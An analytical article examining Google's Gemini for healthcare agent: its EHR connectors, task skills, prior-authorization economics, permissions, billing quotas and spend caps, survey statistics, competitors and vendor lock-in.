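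The product extends the general-purpose Gemini agent that Google introduced in October. In *Google's Gemini for healthcare puts focus 'back on human health'*, Constantin (2026) reports that the product reads records from the Epic and Oracle Health EHRs and draws on billing platforms, clinical guidelines and Medicare datasets. A connection to a third EHR, NextGen, should follow within months. Google currently offers the product only as a preview in the United States. Customers trying it include the hospital chain HCA Healthcare, Highmark Health, Optum, Stanford School of Medicine and Northwell Health, New York's largest health system.

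The agent follows "skills", which are written instructions for particular tasks. Google supplies five, and customers can add their own. The fullest description of the tasks comes from a Japanese technology site, in HelenTech's *Google Cloud、医療向け AI「Gemini for healthcare」を発表* (2026):

| Task | What the agent prepares | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Record synthesis | Current and past problems, allergies, conflicts between medication lists | Check the summary and correct the record |
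| Visit preparation | Recent events, current drugs, missing tests and consent forms | Order the tests and get the consent |
| Prior authorization, for hospitals | Evidence matched to the payer's policy, a list of missing documents, a draft appeal after a denial | Check the file before using it |
| Prior authorization, for payers | The request set against the medical policy, with links to both | Decide whether to approve |
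| Benefit questions | An estimate of what the patient will owe, with the steps shown | Answer the patient |

Gioino (2026) reports in *Google launches Gemini for healthcare* that the agent can't change a patient's record "for now", so a doctor or nurse makes every update and decision. The agent also cites a source for each finding. These citations help a clinician check what is in a summary, but they don't help the clinician notice what the agent left out, such as an allergy.

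Google is selling the same product to hospitals that write prior authorization requests and to payers that review them. This could prevent some misunderstandings about what a policy requires. But a model that misreads the date on a physiotherapist's letter for the hospital may also misread it for the payer, so the payer's review would catch fewer errors.

### What Google has measured so far

The product is less than a month old, so its lack of results doesn't count against it. The numbers that accompanied the launch show the size of the problem. Northwell's chief executive, John D'Angelo, told Gioino that about 400 employees do nothing but fight insurers' denials, and that they get more than 90% of them overturned. Highmark Health's president, Karen Hanlon, recalled that when she asked clinicians what to fix after prior authorization, they said they wanted Highmark to keep working on it.

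Kurian's main figure is that clinicians spend nearly 28 hours a week "manually reconciling information". HelenTech traces the figure to Google Cloud's 2024 study with The Harris Poll and describes it as time spent on documentation and administration, which is a much broader category. It includes writing notes, a job for an AI scribe, so Gemini for healthcare could save only part of the 28 hours.

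Prior authorization is a more promising target. Gioino cites the American Medical Association's estimate that each physician's 40 or so requests a week take about 13 hours of physician and staff time, or just under 20 minutes each. At $60 an hour, that is $19.50 a request. The hypothetical agent from the cost example would cost $10.40 a request at December's prices, including a five-minute check. If the check took 15 minutes, the agent would cost $20.40 and save nothing. The preview customers could time the checks to find out whether an agent saves money.

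Google's evidence of results comes mostly from older projects. Gupta reports that Highmark's Sidekick assistant had 74 active uses, 31 more than a year before, and had passed 6 million prompts. If those prompts produced all of the $27.9 million in value that Highmark reported for 2025, each was worth about $4.65, or just under five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. That could be right, but Gupta calls the value "calculated", and savings of five minutes at a time may never show up in the accounts. Sidekick is also a general assistant that Highmark built for itself, so a hospital can't use its results to judge how well Google's ready-made skills work.

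HCA could offer better evidence by reporting how complete its combined patient records became and what combining them cost. In March 2024, Google Cloud (2024) announced updates to its Healthcare Data Engine, a product for combining patient data. Becker's Hospital Review's *Google Cloud digs deeper into generative AI for healthcare* quotes an HCA executive who said it let the company bring scattered data together into "a comprehensive longitudinal patient record". Two and a half years later, HCA is trying a Google product meant to summarise records from scattered systems. The earlier product combines data, while the new one reads it and prepares work, but an account of HCA's experience with the first would still help other hospitals more than another launch quotation.

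### Connections, permissions and monitoring

The best argument for one platform is that a shared layer needs far fewer links than connecting every tool to every system. Google also maintains the connectors, so a hospital without its own data scientists could use them. Pennic (2026), in *Google Cloud Launches Gemini for Healthcare as an Enterprise Agentic Orchestration Layer*, adds that customers don't need a costly data migration. This offer is friendlier than Google Cloud's advice, in its infrastructure report, that enterprises need to move critical workloads to "AI-ready cloud platforms" to succeed with AI.

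A hospital with a ready-made connector still has to choose reliable forms and merge duplicate records. Because the agent doesn't write to the record, someone also has to enter each approval. At three minutes each, 10,000 approvals a month would take 500 hours. A hospital whose EHR comes from a smaller vendor may have to wait for a connector or pay for a custom one. Small and independent hospitals are already behind in adopting AI, so a platform that starts with the large EHRs may widen the gap.

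Pennic reports that the connectors inherit each user's existing access rights from the source systems, so a nurse who can't open a psychiatric note in the EHR shouldn't be able to get it through the agent either. Duke's developers had to fix a failure of this kind in an early version of Scout. But the hospital keeps all its old sets of permissions and applies them, mistakes included, in one more place. A billing clerk whose EHR access covers far more records than the job requires would once have had to open them one by one, but an agent could search them all in a minute.

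A single platform lets the security team see in one place which agents ran, whose records they opened and which requests failed. That would help the many health systems that still keep track of AI in spreadsheets. Monitoring won't show whether the summaries are right, so each hospital still has to test them.

The platform may even add to the testing a hospital has to do. Constantin reports that customers can choose models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that simple administrative tasks go to cheaper models while complex clinical ones go to stronger ones. This saves money, but a hospital that tested its summaries with one model can't assume that another will make the same errors. The hospital needs to know which model handled each task and to retest when the model changes.

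### Whether one bill is a predictable bill

Customers can pay for Gemini for healthcare per seat or by usage, but no list price seems to be public. Prices for Gemini Enterprise, Google's general workplace product, give a rough idea of the cost. Google Cloud's (2026) price list for British public bodies shows fees from $7 to $60 per user per month, with no volume discount even for buyers who spend over £5 million a year. *Google Targets AI Sticker Shock* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a starting price of $30 for the main business editions. For the imaginary health system's 3,000 clinicians, the monthly total would be $90,000 at $30 each, or $180,000 at $60.

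A seat fee buys a limited amount of use, though it resembles the predictable bill that helped AI scribes spread. Google Cloud's *How billing works in Gemini Enterprise* explains that each seat adds to a quota that all users share. When they use it up, the feature stops until the quota resets, unless the customer has agreed to pay for extra use by the token.

Seats may cover very little of the work of an agent that processes prior authorizations. Suppose 20 employees handle the 10,000 requests a month, and their seats cost $30 each, or $600 in total. The agent's tokens would cost about $10,100 at the 2026 rates for Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, and about $20,300 after those rates double on 1 January. Twenty seats are unlikely to include that much usage, so either the agent stops or the health system pays for nearly all of the work by usage.

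Clinicians who search long records could also exceed their quota. In Gonzales's comparison, 500 heavy users would incur $11,250 a month in token charges from January, compared with $15,000 in seat fees. But each of those users consumes only 11 million tokens a month, about as many as nine average Scout tasks at Duke. A clinician who ran one of these tasks every working day would use more than twice as many tokens, which would cost more than the $30 seat.

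Google has added ways to limit the bill. Google Cloud introduced spending caps with a reference to the "inherent variability" of AI usage, which is a fair description of the problem. The details in Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* matter to a hospital:

- A cap pauses the service until the end of the month unless someone lifts it. Once lifted, it won't stop spending again that month unless someone raises the limit.
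- Google measures spending against the cap at list price. A customer with a 20% discount and a $50,000 cap would lose the service when its real bill reached about $40,000.
- Enforcement isn't instant, and the customer pays for any use that slips through.
- Each cap applies to one service in one project (Google's term for a separately managed account area).

Since the same service covers Gemini Enterprise, custom agents and Google's programming tools, a programmer's runaway agent could use up the month's budget and halt prior authorizations. A hospital can prevent this by putting them in separate projects. It also has to watch the quota itself, because the app sends no alert when the quota runs out. Limits on individual users don't help then, because they apply only while the shared quota lasts, according to Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota*.

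Google takes 10% off token costs for customers who commit for one year and 20% off for those who commit for three. Suppose a health system commits to pay $40,000 a month for use that would otherwise cost $50,000. If its staff use only $30,000 worth, it still owes $40,000, and the unused part doesn't carry over. The commitment makes the bill more predictable, but the health system overpays when use is low.

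One contract with Google would affect each source of uncertainty differently:

| What might change | Effect on the health system's costs |
|---|---|
| Staff use the agent more | None within the quota, then a stoppage or usage charges |
| The agent takes more steps per task | The same |
| Google raises token prices | None on the seat fee until renewal, immediate on usage charges |
| Staff take longer to check drafts | Higher payroll costs, which Google's bill doesn't include |
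| Connecting a local system takes longer | Higher costs for IT staff or consultants |

Consolidation saves on administration. The finance director has one forecast to review, and a quiet month in one department offsets a busy one in another. But it also concentrates the risk of a price rise. If a hospital pays four suppliers $20,000 a month each and one doubles its price, the total rises by 25%, whereas the total doubles if a single supplier provides everything and doubles its price. A hospital also doesn't need a single platform to cap its spending. Axios' *Google targets AI sticker shock with new tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI let customers set monthly limits too.

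### Advanced adopters and managed services

With managed services, a cloud provider runs the servers and software that a customer would otherwise maintain. Google Cloud reports in its infrastructure survey that advanced AI adopters are 50% more likely than other organisations to use fully or primarily managed services. The company presents this as a reason to move to modern cloud platforms.

The 50% is a relative difference. Only 24% of the advanced adopters use managed services, so the share among the others must be about 16%. About three quarters of the most advanced organisations evidently reached that stage without relying mainly on these services.

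The eight-point gap could arise even if managed services did nothing for anyone's AI projects. Suppose that 30% of young companies use managed services, because they never built data centres, while only 10% of older companies do. Suppose also that young companies make up 70% of the advanced adopters and 30% of the rest:

| | Per 100 advanced adopters | Per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Young companies | 70, of which 21 use managed services | 30, of which 9 do |
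| Older companies | 30, of which 3 do | 70, of which 7 do |
| Total using managed services | 24 | 16 |

These invented numbers reproduce Google's result exactly, although within each age group the advanced adopters are no more likely to use managed services than other hospitals. In this example, buying managed services would not make an old hospital more likely to become an advanced adopter.

Progress with AI could also lead organisations to use managed services, because an organisation with fifty AI tools has more servers to hand over than one with two. Google Cloud also defines advanced adopters partly as organisations that "actively seek out and adopt new AI solutions", and people who like buying new technology probably buy more managed services too.

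The survey also predates Gemini for healthcare by ten months, and managed services can come from more than one supplier, so even a causal effect wouldn't show that a single platform is better. HCA could test this by introducing the platform at a randomly chosen half of the participating hospitals and comparing staff time, denials and total cost per request between the two halves six months later.

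### Other ways to get from pilot to platform

Interest in platforms extends beyond the companies that sell them. The interview with Ritu Agarwal of Johns Hopkins was headlined "From pilot to platform", and Hughes wrote in the introduction that healthcare has spent most of three decades laying the groundwork for AI. Some of the change is also managerial. In April 2025, executives at Highmark and Hackensack told Axios that they had stopped treating AI as a set of departmental initiatives and made it part of their core strategy. Hackensack's head of AI had begun reporting to the chief executive, with oversight from the board. Both organizations were Google customers, but they made this change well before Google launched its healthcare agent.

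A health system that uses one EHR everywhere may do better with the EHR vendor's built-in AI, which, unlike Google's agent, can write to the record. Google has more to offer when the work crosses several systems, as it does at a company like Highmark that owns both hospitals and an insurer.

Google also has direct competitors. Hughes (2026), in *Google Cloud debuts Gemini for healthcare*, calls Google the latest big technology company to launch an agent platform for healthcare. Amazon works partly through other companies. Pennic (2026), in *Innovaccer and AWS Announce Multi-Year Strategic Collaboration to Scale Agentic AI*, describes a deal under which Innovaccer, a healthcare software company, will run its agents for health systems on Amazon's cloud.

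Specialist tools can be worth their extra contracts if they do one job better. If a specialist's prior authorization drafts took four minutes to check instead of five, the imaginary health system would save $10,000 a month in staff time, enough to pay for a good deal of integration. Customers who choose a specialist may still depend indirectly on a large cloud company. AGS Health, which handles billing work for hospitals, builds on Amazon's agent software, according to Pennic (2026), in *AGS Health Launches InnovationWorks™ Center of Excellence to Scale Revenue Cycle AI*. Waystar, another billing specialist, works with Google Cloud.

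Hospitals can also build their own tools on open models, which anyone can download and run, so no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price. This suits a large teaching hospital with steady demand better than a rural one, because the hospital pays for its own server and engineers. A hospital can also build its own tools and still buy from Google. Stanford built ChatEHR, and its medical school is among Google's launch customers.

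### Lock-in and Google's reply

A customer is locked in when leaving a supplier would cost more than staying. Suppose a health system writes 30 skills, and rewriting and testing each for another platform would take an engineer three weeks. At $4,000 a week, leaving would cost $360,000. Over a three-year contract, Google could raise the bill by nearly $120,000 a year before leaving became cheaper.

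Google replies that the platform is open. Customers can use other companies' models and add agents from outside partners. The headline on Pennic's article about the launch also mentions connectors that use MCP, the open format for linking models to other software. Under Google's British price list, taking data out is free. Since skills are largely written instructions, a hospital could reuse much of their text elsewhere.

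This reply answers part of the objection. A hospital that dislikes Google's models can switch to Anthropic's, but it would still reach them through Google's platform, under Google's terms. Data is also the easy part to move. The hospital would have to test every skill again with the new agent, and that may take longer than rewriting the instructions.

The IT managers in Google's own infrastructure survey seem to want both the convenience of a single platform and the freedom to leave it. In the survey, 69% rated a full-stack platform, which supplies everything from computing power to finished agents, as a critical requirement. Yet only 15% said they mainly use a single public cloud for generative AI, and Google Cloud calls a mix of several clouds and in-house computers "the new standard".

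A health system that wants Google's connectors can make it easier to switch later by storing the text of its skills and its test cases outside the platform and trying them on a rival product once a year. It should also be cautious about the three-year discount, because in return for saving 20% on tokens it would lose the ability to threaten to leave just as Google's prices are changing.
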